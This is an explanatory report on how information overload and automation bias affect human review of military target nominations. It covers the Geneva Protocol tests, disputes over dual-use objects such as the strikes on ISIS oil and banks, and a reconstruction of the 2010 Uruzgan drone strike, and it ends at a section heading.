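# Information overload and reliance on machine analysis in military targeting

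## What a reviewer must decide before a strike

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, check the choice and carry out the attack. Forces with modern sensors collect far more data, from sources such as drones, satellites and intercepted communications, than their staff can examine. Software now sorts that data and proposes targets. People are supposed to check each proposal before anyone fires. If they fail to catch a wrong target, the strike can kill many civilians, as happened in 2026 at a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) puts the reported death toll there at over 150.

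A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or by software, to attack a particular object or person. Verification means checking that the nominated target is what its record describes and that the law allows an attack on it. Information overload begins when more material arrives than reviewers can assess in the time they have. Suppose three analysts each work eight hours a day and need 40 minutes to review one nomination properly, so that together they can handle 36 a day. If software sends them 100, either 64 wait or, even without an order to check less carefully, the average review shrinks to a little over 14 minutes.

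### From sensor to strike

Procedures differ between armed forces, but an invented case shows the usual order. Over several nights, a drone films lorries arriving at a vehicle repair depot on the edge of a town. The camera records their shape and heat, but not who owns them or what happens under the depot's roof. Software matches the lorries to a military type, links the depot to a phone carried by a brigade's supply officer, and nominates the depot as a target.

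The nomination then needs a record, which in the US system is an electronic target folder holding the evidence for what a place is. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of a building that might be an insurgent group's weapons cache or might be a general store full of civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, have standards for the folder's contents, for vetting and validation, and for removing targets from a list. In vetting, intelligence agencies test the evidence. Validation is the later check that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Most people further along the chain work from the folder rather than the original video, so a mistake in the folder tends to carry through to later decisions.

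The analyst sees more of the evidence than anyone else: the dated images, the intercepts, informants' reports, and whatever score the software attached. An analyst can reject the depot as a target because the images are too old, because the lorries look like a haulage firm's, or because a second source contradicts the first. But the analyst usually can't see anything the sensors missed.

Staff then have to combine nominations from several places into one list. Under the US Army's *FM 6-20-10*, a manual that no longer describes current practice, an intelligence centre combined its own proposals with those from higher headquarters, and a coordinating office removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A ranked list is convenient for a commander, but an entry with thin evidence looks much like one with good evidence.

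A military lawyer reads the folder together with an estimate of civilian harm, the no-strike list of protected places, and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The lawyer can object that the evidence does not meet the legal tests, or that a different weapon or time would harm fewer people. The lawyer normally relies on the analyst to identify the lorries. The objection is usually advice that a commander may overrule, and its influence depends on the lawyers' standing. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and argues that this undermined legal oversight of combat.

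The commander gets the shortest version, with a summary, a map, the harm estimate, the legal advice, a proposed weapon and a time. The commander can refuse or delay the strike, order more surveillance or change the weapon, and is responsible for the decision. The unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reporters read, keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever automated tool they use, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

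The crew that fires comes last. A pilot who sees a bus unloading passengers in the depot yard can break off the attack. Sailors who launch a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away may have no view of the target, in which case the last look at it came some steps earlier, perhaps days before. After the strike, staff judge what it achieved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) called this phase "combat assessment" in an edition of the doctrine that later editions have replaced.

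### The legal tests

Most of the rules that reviewers apply are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Its basic rule is that forces may direct attacks only at military objectives.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the brigade repairs its lorries at the depot this week, the depot contributes through its use. If the brigade has left the region, that contribution has ended and destroying the depot probably gains nothing, so relying on an outdated record can lead to an unlawful attack even if the record was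 accurate when it was made.

If a reviewer is unsure whether fighters are using a normally civilian place, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action, Article 52(3) requires the reviewer to presume that they are not. A commercial garage also seems to be covered, since the treaty lists these places only as examples. Article 50 likewise requires the reviewer to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

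Article 57 covers the conduct of the attack. Those who plan or decide on it must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon and method, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, which is the rule of proportionality.

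They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty gives no formula for judging proportionality, such as how to weigh a brigade's lorries against a mechanic's life, so two honest commanders can reach different answers from the same target folder.

States commonly read "feasible" in these rules as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. On that reading, a patrol under fire has to check less than a headquarters planning next week's strikes. The standard is harder to apply to a headquarters that is short of time because its own software produces nominations faster than its staff can read them. The Department of Defense maintains that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they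 have. The ICRC, in the observations it published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on software in military decisions, warns that time pressure can endanger civilians if it prevents a thorough look at the available sources. Both statements can be true, and neither settles how far a force may shorten its own checks and still claim to have done everything feasible.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it is not a party. It is still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states that they accept as law. The ICRC notes that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law. The United States accepts the duties to distinguish, to respect proportionality and to take feasible precautions as custom, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses almost the same definition of a military objective as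 Article 52(2).

The rule on doubt was more disputed. The manual's first edition, of 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, which leading experts called a "clear error", according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Another post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series quotes the Pentagon's argument that fighters would exploit a presumption and stop keeping themselves apart from civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to Article 52(3), but the treaty's presumption applies "in case of doubt", while the American one ends once the information indicates a military objective. Commanders must judge in good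 faith how strong that indication needs to be.

### Two judgements for a dual-use object

The depot also services the town's buses and ambulances, so it is a dual-use object, meaning a place or thing that serves both civilians and a fighting force. The usual examples are bridges, power stations and data centres, and *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) adds homes, schools and banks. In arms control, "dual-use" has an older, separate meaning. It describes goods and technology with both civilian and military applications, such as a chemical used to make both pesticide and nerve gas. Arms control is concerned with who may export such items, which is a separate question from whether a commander may bomb a building.

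The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that under the law of armed conflict, an object is either a military objective or a civilian object. Labelling a depot "dual-purpose" because it repairs both a brigade's lorries and a town's ambulances therefore doesn't establish whether it can lawfully be attacked. A reviewer must decide whether the depot contributes to the brigade's operations now and whether its loss would hurt them. The reviewer must also assess the civilian harm, including who is inside and what would happen to the town if its ambulances had nowhere to go for repairs. Even if the nomination is right about the lorries, the attack would be unlawful if the civilian harm would be excessive.

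The two judgements also need different evidence. Drone video is good at showing lorries, but someone has to find out from other sources how many ambulances the town has and whether another garage could take them. Software that works from sensor data may therefore give a confident answer on military use and none on civilian harm, and an overloaded reviewer can easily mistake that answer for a complete case.

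Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a building counts in the proportionality analysis when another part has a military use. Mark Lattimer, who directs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, sets out the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). When Israel destroyed the Jalaa media building in Gaza in 2021, it took the view that Hamas's use of part of the building made the whole structure a military objective, so damage to the civilian offices did not count. Some other militaries reason the same way, but the ICRC does not. On the Israeli view, a reviewer would still count harm to the mechanics in the depot, but not damage to the civilian half of the workshop. The difference is modest for a garage, but Lattimer points out that for a power grid it could mean extensive harm that spreads well beyond the site.

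He also finds the word "purpose" loose. Lawyers understand it as intended future use, but the US manual's wording is "intended or possible use in the future", which could cover almost any garage.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations to a person who decides. Such systems can describe (these are lorries), predict (they will return tonight) or prescribe (strike the depot before they do), according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A program that ranks sixty buildings by how likely they are to shelter military vehicles is a decision support system, because nothing happens to the buildings until someone acts on the ranking. The Maven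 Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, is also a decision support system. The American company Palantir makes it, and it grew out of an earlier programme called Project Maven.

Older decision support systems followed rules that people wrote, and the same input always gave the same output. Newer ones use machine learning to derive rules from examples, then apply those rules to new data. The ICRC observes that this makes it harder for a user to understand how the software reached a result, and therefore harder to spot a bad one.

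Blanchard and Bruun define an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. It operates only in the attack phase of the targeting process, whereas decision support systems can be used in every phase, from planning to the assessment afterwards. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier attacks the bus. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, a person must still accept the output and act on it before the bus is attacked, so this safeguard works only if that person notices the mistake.

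In practice, the line between decision support and autonomous weapons can shift. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, whose operator decides whether to fire in manual mode but not in "auto-fire" mode, though the equipment is the same. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapon" is unsettled. Decision support can also become more autonomous without any change to the weapon. The ICRC warns that when one program merges steps that several people used to take, the human may be left only to approve or refuse a finished plan, and may become a "rubber stamp". In its view, a commander who bases a legal assessment on a single output of such a system is unlikely to have met the duty to weigh all available information.

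### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the software labels a town's water tankers as military fuel lorries, and the analyst approves the label although the water company's name is legible in the picture. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the software warns of medical sites close to a target, but a clinic that opened next to the target last month is not yet in the database, so the analyst gets no warning and doesn't check for medical sites.

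Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects correct automated advice in favour of their own judgement. Suppose the software correctly reports that the military lorries left a depot a week ago. An analyst who distrusts the software because it once mistook a school bus for a troop carrier ignores the report and keeps the depot on the target list, which puts civilians at risk.

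A single decision is not enough to identify any of these. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer has no better evidence, accepting its advice is sensible, even though that advice will be wrong about five times in 100. Showing bias requires knowing how accurate the advice was and what else the reviewer could have seen. Experimenters can control both, but they are much harder to reconstruct after a real strike.

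One useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that human reviewers reject. In an invented example, if 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the catch rate is 80 per cent, reviewers stop 40 and let 10 through. If the volume then doubles, the software stays equally accurate, and haste lowers the catch rate to 60 per cent, 40 of the 100 wrong nominations get through, four times as many. Whether haste has that effect would have to be tested. Reviewers' performance should also be measured by the share of correct nominations they reject, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100 per cent.

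## How the class of dual-use objects grew

Armies attacked bridges, railways and mills long before anyone called them dual-use. In 1864 General William Sherman's Union troops wrecked railway track and cotton mills on their march through Georgia. The Union's 1863 code of war allowed this because it permitted almost any destruction that helped an army win. Nobody needed a label for objects with two uses until the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the 1977 Protocol separated military objectives from protected civilian objects.

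Hathaway and colleagues argue that the United States has since blurred that line, beginning with the 1991 Gulf War, and that other states have followed. They say the category now includes civilian buildings that an armed group moves into, and businesses such as bakeries and oil wells that fund or feed the group. With each addition, reviewers have another type of record to check, often a more difficult one.

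### From bridges to banknotes

After Iraq occupied Kuwait, the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges and electricity supply. The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that planners had normally scheduled attacks on known dual-use facilities at night, when fewer people would be inside or on the streets.

The military case for attacking a bridge is easy to follow. The Islamic State group (ISIS) seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, and during the battle to retake it, coalition aircraft destroyed all five major bridges to cut the group's supplies. Hathaway and colleagues describe how the loss of the bridges also helped trap civilians with ISIS in the west of the city for the last months of the fighting.

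A power station is usually further removed from combat. After Russia struck one in Kyiv in April 2024, Vladimir Putin said such attacks affected Ukraine's military industry "in a very direct way". They also affect everyone else on the grid, and Lattimer's post for the Lieber Institute describes repeated attacks over the previous winter that left large parts of Kyiv and other cities without light.

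Attackers strike oil and cash to destroy the enemy's income. In December 2016 the coalition published a video of an airstrike on 168 tanker trucks in central Syria, which it said would reduce ISIS's revenue. The drivers were often civilians. Hathaway and colleagues found eleven attacks on oil targets in which the coalition acknowledged harming civilians, and in eight of them aircrews had fired, or tried to fire, warning shots. Some drivers ran but returned to their trucks after the aircrew had released its weapons, and five died this way in one strike. In some of its assessments, the coalition had accepted in advance that one driver might die per truck and judged this "not excessive".

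On 11 January 2016 the coalition bombed what it called a "cash and finance distribution center" in East Mosul. Residents knew the building as Zuhoor Bank and said that civilians still used it after ISIS took it over. The reporter Azmat Khan later established at the site that the strike had killed a man who lived nearby, Akram Jawad al-Naemi, and injured at least seven others. Between January 2016 and September 2017 the coalition struck at least 36 financial targets, most of them in Mosul.

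### Broadcasters, networks and data centres

In June 2017 the coalition attacked several ISIS media sites in Mayadin, in eastern Syria, including a site that broadcast ISIS propaganda and a street kiosk that the group used as a media office. Businesses and civilians surrounded the sites, and the coalition admitted that it had killed twelve civilians.

There is less evidence on mobile networks. Hathaway and colleagues list cell towers among the communications hubs that ISIS held and the coalition struck, but they don't describe a particular attack. They also note that ISIS had banned civilians from using phones and the internet, so losing a tower harmed those civilians less than it would harm people who rely on their phones to call an ambulance.

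In October 2022 a Russian foreign ministry official told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civil infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliation strike". Russia's state news agency reported the remark as applying to American commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine. Hackers had already attacked a commercial satellite network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion. They disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, whose customers included the Ukrainian military as well as homes and businesses across Europe, but did not affect the satellite itself. The European Union later attributed the operation to Russia.

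Commercial data centres in the Gulf came under attack in 2026. Amazon announced on 3 March that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes the company's account of structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, and describes the strikes as part of Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli bombing. Customers across the region had trouble reaching computing, storage and database services. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline.

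Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the Gulf's data centres dual-use by using them to serve its military. That could explain why Iran chose such targets, but whether the strikes were lawful depends on each building's military role at the time. Destroying a data centre may also bring little advantage if its work can move elsewhere. Amazon advised its customers to back up their data and consider shifting to other regions, and a military customer with copies elsewhere could also move its work.

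### What the strike records measure

The best numbers on dual-use targeting come from the American-led air campaign against ISIS. Hathaway and colleagues extracted 32,376 targets from 9,611 entries in the coalition's press releases from October 2014 to December 2018. An entry may cover several strikes, and a strike may have several targets, so neither figure is a count of strikes.

The researchers used software to reduce the words in each entry to their stems, removed verbs, numbers and place names, and sorted the remaining terms by hand. For example, an entry for 30 September 2017 lists three strikes near Abu Kamal, in Syria, which destroyed an ISIS wellhead and engaged two tactical units. The clean-up left two target terms, "wellhead" and "tacticalunit". The researchers classed the first as oil infrastructure and the second as military. They had one category for military personnel, equipment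 and facilities, and fourteen for dual-use objects, from water systems and homes to vehicles and terrain.

Military targets were by far the most common. Vehicles were the most common dual-use category in both Mosul and Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital. They appeared more than 3,000 times across the whole campaign, in roughly one target in eleven. "Terrain" appeared more than 300 times. Hospitals, schools and mosques never appeared, and prisons appeared once.

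The paper itself shows that those zeros can't be right, by comparing the press releases with reporting from the strike sites and with more than 1,300 internal assessments of civilian casualties, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. In December 2015 the coalition released a video of an attack on a car-bomb factory at Qayyarah, in Iraq. ISIS did store explosives there, but the compound was also the town's main water-treatment plant, which was still working. Nobody could have known from the original announcement to count the target as water infrastructure. When Khan and a colleague first asked about the attack, the coalition replied that its nearest strike that day had landed more than 600 metres away. When shown its own videos, it conceded that its log kept only one coordinate for a group of hits.

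The researchers therefore consider their dual-use figures an underestimate, which is convincing for hospitals, schools and water plants but less so for vehicles. They counted a vehicle as dual-use unless the coalition had specifically identified it as military, so the total would include a pickup that only fighters drove. This could inflate the count, but the press releases don't contain enough detail to show by how much.

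The counts also depend heavily on where the fighting was. The coalition carried out an average of 189 strikes a month in Mosul and 704 in Raqqa, where it had urged civilians to leave and its local allies had fewer heavy weapons. Yet homes ranked third among dual-use targets in Mosul and only sixth in Raqqa. Attacks on Mosul's transport fell partly because the city's five bridges were already gone. A rise or fall between two quarters may therefore reflect a new battle or a shortage of remaining targets, rather than a change in what commanders considered lawful.

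The article states that the range of dual-use targets "has grown in both type and scale" in recent decades. Its dataset begins in 2014 and covers one campaign, so it cannot show growth since the Gulf War. For that, the article relies on a history of successive wars. The history supports the claim that the United States now openly defends attacking more kinds of object. NATO added categories of target during its 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, and the strikes on ISIS's banks and cash followed changes in American legal texts. Growth in the number of targets is plausible, but the article asserts it without demonstrating it. The claim of growth also depends on the starting point. A US Air Force major wrote in 1994 that planners had considered electric power a critical target in every war since the Second World War.

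### The dispute over revenue and infrastructure

The treaty refers to a contribution to "military action", but the US Military Commissions Act of 2009 more broadly covers objects that contribute to an opponent's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". In a 2013 targeting publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed that attacks on war-sustaining objects were lawful and accepted that the objects' connection to the war effort might be indirect. Under the American wording, an oil well can qualify because its owner uses the proceeds to fund the war effort.

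France, Britain and Russia defended bombing ISIS's oil by pointing to the money it brought the group. France's defence minister said in 2015 that ISIS used black-market sales to pay for weapons. There is also a military argument for the broader reading. After the 1999 war, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, argued that limits imposed by allies had lengthened the campaign unnecessarily by keeping roads, bridges and fuel stores off the early target lists. If attacks on an enemy's income or supplies shorten a war, they may also prevent later deaths.

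If paying an armed group is enough to make something a target, it is hard to set a limit. ISIS governed cities, so a bakery that paid tax to it would be a target too. The offices that collected its taxes also distributed charity to the poor. Hathaway and colleagues warn that in a war against a group that lives among civilians, this reasoning could reach almost anything. Some American allies have resisted it. When the United States pressed NATO forces in Afghanistan to attack the drugs trade that funded the insurgency, several members objected that their soldiers could face lawsuits at home for killing noncombatants.

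The argument for attacking revenue sources is most persuasive when someone can trace the money to weapons or fighters' pay and show that losing it would soon hurt operations. A reviewer would need financial intelligence for that, because knowing that ISIS earned money from oil doesn't establish what a particular truck contributed.

Power stations are a different case because armies plainly use electricity. The Pentagon's law of war manual generally classes them as military objectives because of their importance to a state's military. In 2022, however, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Russia's deliberate targeting of Ukraine's "civilian power grid" a war crime. Hathaway and colleagues see a contradiction between the manual and Milley's statement. The two are in some tension, but Milley also complained of excessive damage and suffering, which can make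 even an attack on a military objective unlawful. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over the strikes on Ukraine's grid.

Sources also disagree about how many states accept the broader readings. Hathaway and colleagues attribute them to "a small handful of states", too few to create customary law. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, considers the narrower question of whether one military room makes a whole building a military objective. Drawing on decades of work with armed forces, he reports that many militaries believe it does or hold something close to that view, and he quotes Denmark's 2020 manual, under which "the entire object constitutes a military objective". He adds that Israel's military still counts harm to civilian property inside, such as furniture,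 and that its lawyers say it tries to spare the parts its enemy isn't using. Schmitt classes those efforts as policy rather than a legal requirement.

Schmitt wrote four years before the Yale article, but his evidence weakens its suggestion that only a few states hold the whole-building view. That evidence concerns buildings, so it does not help the case for attacking oil or cash. The article's other complaint is that the label "dual-use" makes people less reluctant to attack schools and homes. This may be true, but it is harder to assess because strike counts cannot show how the label affected the people who chose the targets.

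### Why these objects take longer to check

A barracks will probably still house soldiers a year after it is built, and few civilian services depend on it. A bank or clinic can change hands within a week and may serve both military and civilian users throughout.

In besieged west Mosul, people turned homes into clinics that treated both civilians and ISIS fighters. Local sources reported that a strike there in March 2017 had hit an emergency hospital. Coalition assessors dismissed the report because they found no hospital listed for the buildings in a military database. Hathaway and colleagues found no sign in the assessment that anyone had asked whether the database was current. Outdated records also come up in the Minab school strike of 2026.

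Knowing an object's history doesn't settle its present use either. In April 2017 the coalition bombed a suspected ISIS weapons factory near Tal Afar, Iraq. Analysts knew the building had been a wheat mill. A source said afterwards that ISIS's agricultural bureau had also been using it to hand out rations. The coalition identified three civilians killed in the strike. An analyst who assumed that weapons production had replaced the building's civilian use would have missed the people coming for food.

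A reviewer also has to look beyond the part of the site that interests the attacker. In February 2017 the coalition struck twelve points in the Tahir apartment complex, a three-storey building in west Mosul that it took for an ISIS headquarters. Surveillance had shown displaced families throughout the building, but the analysts had studied people's movements only around the section where they believed ISIS was, not around all twelve points of impact. Khan found that at least twenty civilians had died. Even perfect video of a data centre would be of limited use, because the roof and cooling units look the same whether the servers inside run a bank's payments or an army's maps.

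Attacking a dual-use object can also harm people who were never near it. ISIS controlled Syria's Tabqa Dam, but civilians still worked there, and it supplied water and electricity to Raqqa and the surrounding region. The dam was on the no-strike list, and engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned against attacking it. In March 2017, a US special operations unit bypassed the normal vetting by calling its attack on the dam an emergency act of self-defence. In its records, the coalition described the targets there as "terrain denial". Three 2,000-pound bombs started a fire in the control room and disabled equipment, and the reservoir began to rise. Hundreds of thousands of people lived in the valley below. Workers prevented a collapse only because the warring sides secretly agreed to pause the fighting for repairs.

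Estimating such effects takes knowledge of pumps, power lines and who depends on them. Reviewers had little past experience to draw on, because the Pentagon counted deaths and injuries from its weapons but did not track deaths from dirty water after a strike wrecked a treatment plant. Software can also lack relevant data. The ICRC warns that opposing forces' deceptive behaviour quickly makes a system's training data obsolete, so a program that recognised last year's weapons stores may not recognise this year's.

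Suppose, for illustration, that a force keeps records on 20,000 dual-use objects and an analyst needs two hours to check each one properly. Checking every record once a year takes 40,000 hours, or 25 analysts if each has 1,600 hours a year for the task. Quarterly checks take 160,000 hours and 100 analysts, and a record could still be almost three months old when someone relies on it. If the force doubles the list by adding banks, phone masts and data centres, it needs 200 analysts for quarterly checks.

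The force could save effort by frequently checking only the objects most likely to change. Monthly checks on 2,000 objects would take 48,000 hours a year and annual checks on the other 18,000 would take 36,000, which together would require about 53 analysts. This works only if the force can tell in advance which objects will change, and a family home that becomes a clinic would probably be in the annual group.

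The force could also leave the old records alone and check an object only when someone nominates it. That avoids work on objects that nobody proposes to attack, but the two-hour check then comes when commanders are most impatient. If software nominated 100 of the objects in one day, the checks would take 200 hours, a full eight-hour shift for all 25 of the original analysts.

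## The Uruzgan strike of 2010 and its overloaded drone crew

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles in southern Afghanistan, near the edge of Uruzgan province. A Predator drone had filmed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours, and everyone in them was a civilian. No software had nominated the vehicles as targets or suggested who was inside, so automation bias cannot explain the mistake. US officials later blamed information overload. Army investigators put more weight on a drone crew that expected and wanted to find fighters.

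Major General Timothy McHale led that investigation, and its file is more than 2,000 pages long. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory begins a long reconstruction of the strike from that file. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of the crew's conversation and radio traffic in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The military has not released the drone's video, and most of the text chat from that morning is missing from the public record.

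### Who was watching and who could talk to whom

A team of twelve US Special Forces soldiers landed near the village of Khod at about 03:00, with some fifty Afghan soldiers and police. They had come to find a bomb factory but could not start searching until 06:15. While they waited, they intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. Just before 05:00, an AC-130 gunship overhead found vehicles five or six kilometres away. The team's air controller, who relayed messages between the captain in command and the aircraft, had no picture of the vehicles but immediately replied that "those vehicles are bad", as Gregory reports in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020).

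Most of the passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Some of the men hoped to find work in Iran. Other passengers were students returning to university or people with medical appointments.

The gunship's sensors could not show whether there were women or children in the vehicles, so its commander asked the Predator's crew to look. The crew, at an air base in Nevada, consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator who aimed the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator who handled the text chat. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage, and staff at special operations headquarters in Kandahar and Bagram could also see it.

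The captain, who would decide whether to attack, could see neither the video nor the chat. He had left the portable video receiver behind, partly because he expected analysts with large screens to watch the video. If a screener spotted a child, the screener typed a message to the coordinator, who read it out to the pilot. The pilot could then radio it to the air controller, who told the captain. The screeners could not hear what the pilot passed on, and the drone crew did not know that the captain's team had no video.

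The video was poor. Until after sunrise it was in infrared, which shows people as warm shapes. To get more detail, the sensor operator zoomed in on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all male. This left the two vehicles behind it, which carried the women and children, mostly out of the frame.

### What happened to the reports of children

In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory sets the screeners' messages beside the crew's talk and the pilot's radio calls.

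| Time | Screeners' message | Crew's reaction | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | One child near an SUV, then two children | The sensor operator didn't believe it, and the pilot asked why they hadn't said "possible" | "Two possible children", and a possible rifle |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helping a child into the SUV | They thought they saw a struggle in the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" |
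| About 07:10 | The vehicles are too far from the troops to be outflanking them | The coordinator replied that jets had frightened the vehicles earlier | Nothing about the screeners' view |
| After 07:30 | 21 military-age males, no women, two possible children | The sensor operator put the children at about 12 | The screeners' count, then "early teens", then "only one adolescent" |

The wording of the early messages comes from a sergeant at Bagram who read the chat log aloud to McHale's team. None of the messages he read contained the word "possible", although he later maintained that every call before the attack had been a possible one. If his reading was accurate, the pilot added the word himself. The pilot told the investigators that he called something "possible" whenever a screener reported it and his crew was unsure.

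The screeners accepted the change from children to teenagers and then revised their count to a single adolescent, so the crew was not solely responsible for the final description. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although nobody had reported seeing the adolescent with one.

### What the captain knew when he approved the attack

Doubt about weapons tended to disappear as people passed reports on. At 05:34 the screeners reported a "possible weapon" on one man. Two minutes later, the log in Kandahar recorded a message from the captain that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. The captain then asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an unofficial label that meant fighting might start. The duty officers passed on his request without that qualification, and the helicopter crews took off believing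 that up to 50 Taliban, with heavy weapons on trucks, were closing in on the team. McHale found that observers positively identified only three weapons during the whole observation, and these may have been one weapon seen three times. Rifles were common in rural Afghanistan, so three among so many men were weak evidence of an attack.

At first the vehicles drove towards Khod. Shortly before 07:00 two F-15 jets flew over, against the captain's wishes, and the vehicles turned west. They might have been leaving or circling round to attack from another side. The screeners typed that the vehicles were leaving. The pilot told investigators that assuming an attack was "the most conservative call", meaning the safest for the American troops.

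The captain also relied on information that did not come from the drone. At 07:44 his team heard another radio order for fighters to gather. His outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an approaching attack. He could not check whether anyone in the three vehicles had sent or received the radio messages, but he concluded that the vehicles were part of a force surrounding him.

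Headquarters in Kandahar reached the opposite conclusion. The officer on night duty had been in the post for three weeks and usually followed eight to ten operations at once. The three more senior officers were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. His replacement fetched a military lawyer, who arrived shortly after 08:00, read a printout of the chat, watched the video and asked for the distance to the troops, which was 12.8 km. The lawyer saw no hostile act or intent, and thought anyone the screeners could recognise as a child in such poor video must be quite young. Headquarters agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

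The captain never heard of this plan. He said he had told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to approve an attack, but investigators could not confirm this because the reports available to them ended at 06:50. The helicopters fired at 08:46, according to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder's (2021) study of how the crew used the rules on force. Within six minutes someone reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone identified children.

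Holder reports that elders from the victims' villages identified 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. The Army nevertheless made 23 payments to families for deaths. Medical helicopters took twelve survivors to military hospitals.

### How too much information damages judgement

Eleven months later, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported a new explanation from Air Force and Army officials. The officials said the crew did not pay enough attention to solid reports of children because it had to watch video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry said anonymously that the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

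One effect of overload is divided attention, since a person reading a message has to look away from the video or stop listening to the radio. Shanker and Richtel describe a lieutenant at an air base in Virginia who watched ten overhead screens for twelve hours a day, with up to 30 chats open, a telephone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. In Army tests in Florida, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them.

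Attention also declines with time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for occasional irregular movements, and within half an hour they began to miss more of the movements. The crew and screeners watched the vehicles for several times that long.

People are also bad at finding things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. After many empty pictures, people tend to give up sooner on the next one. The exact rates would not carry over to a drone crew, because the volunteers searched still pictures and no one's life depended on the result.

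The last mechanism is the loss of qualifiers. "One man may have a rifle" takes longer to say and type than "armed men", and a busy person relaying the message may keep only the part that seems to call for action. The next person cannot tell anything is missing. The Kandahar log and the helicopter crews' briefing both fit this pattern.

Fading vigilance and the difficulty of spotting rare items could explain why nobody reported the women. One survivor said that both men and women got out when the vehicles stopped for dawn prayers, at about 06:17, yet the screeners counted no women more than an hour later. Infrared video alone may explain this, because it hides most of what distinguishes a man from a woman at a distance. Neither fading vigilance nor rarity explains what happened to the children, because the screeners reported them within half an hour of the Predator's arrival.

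### Whether the crew was overloaded or had made up its mind

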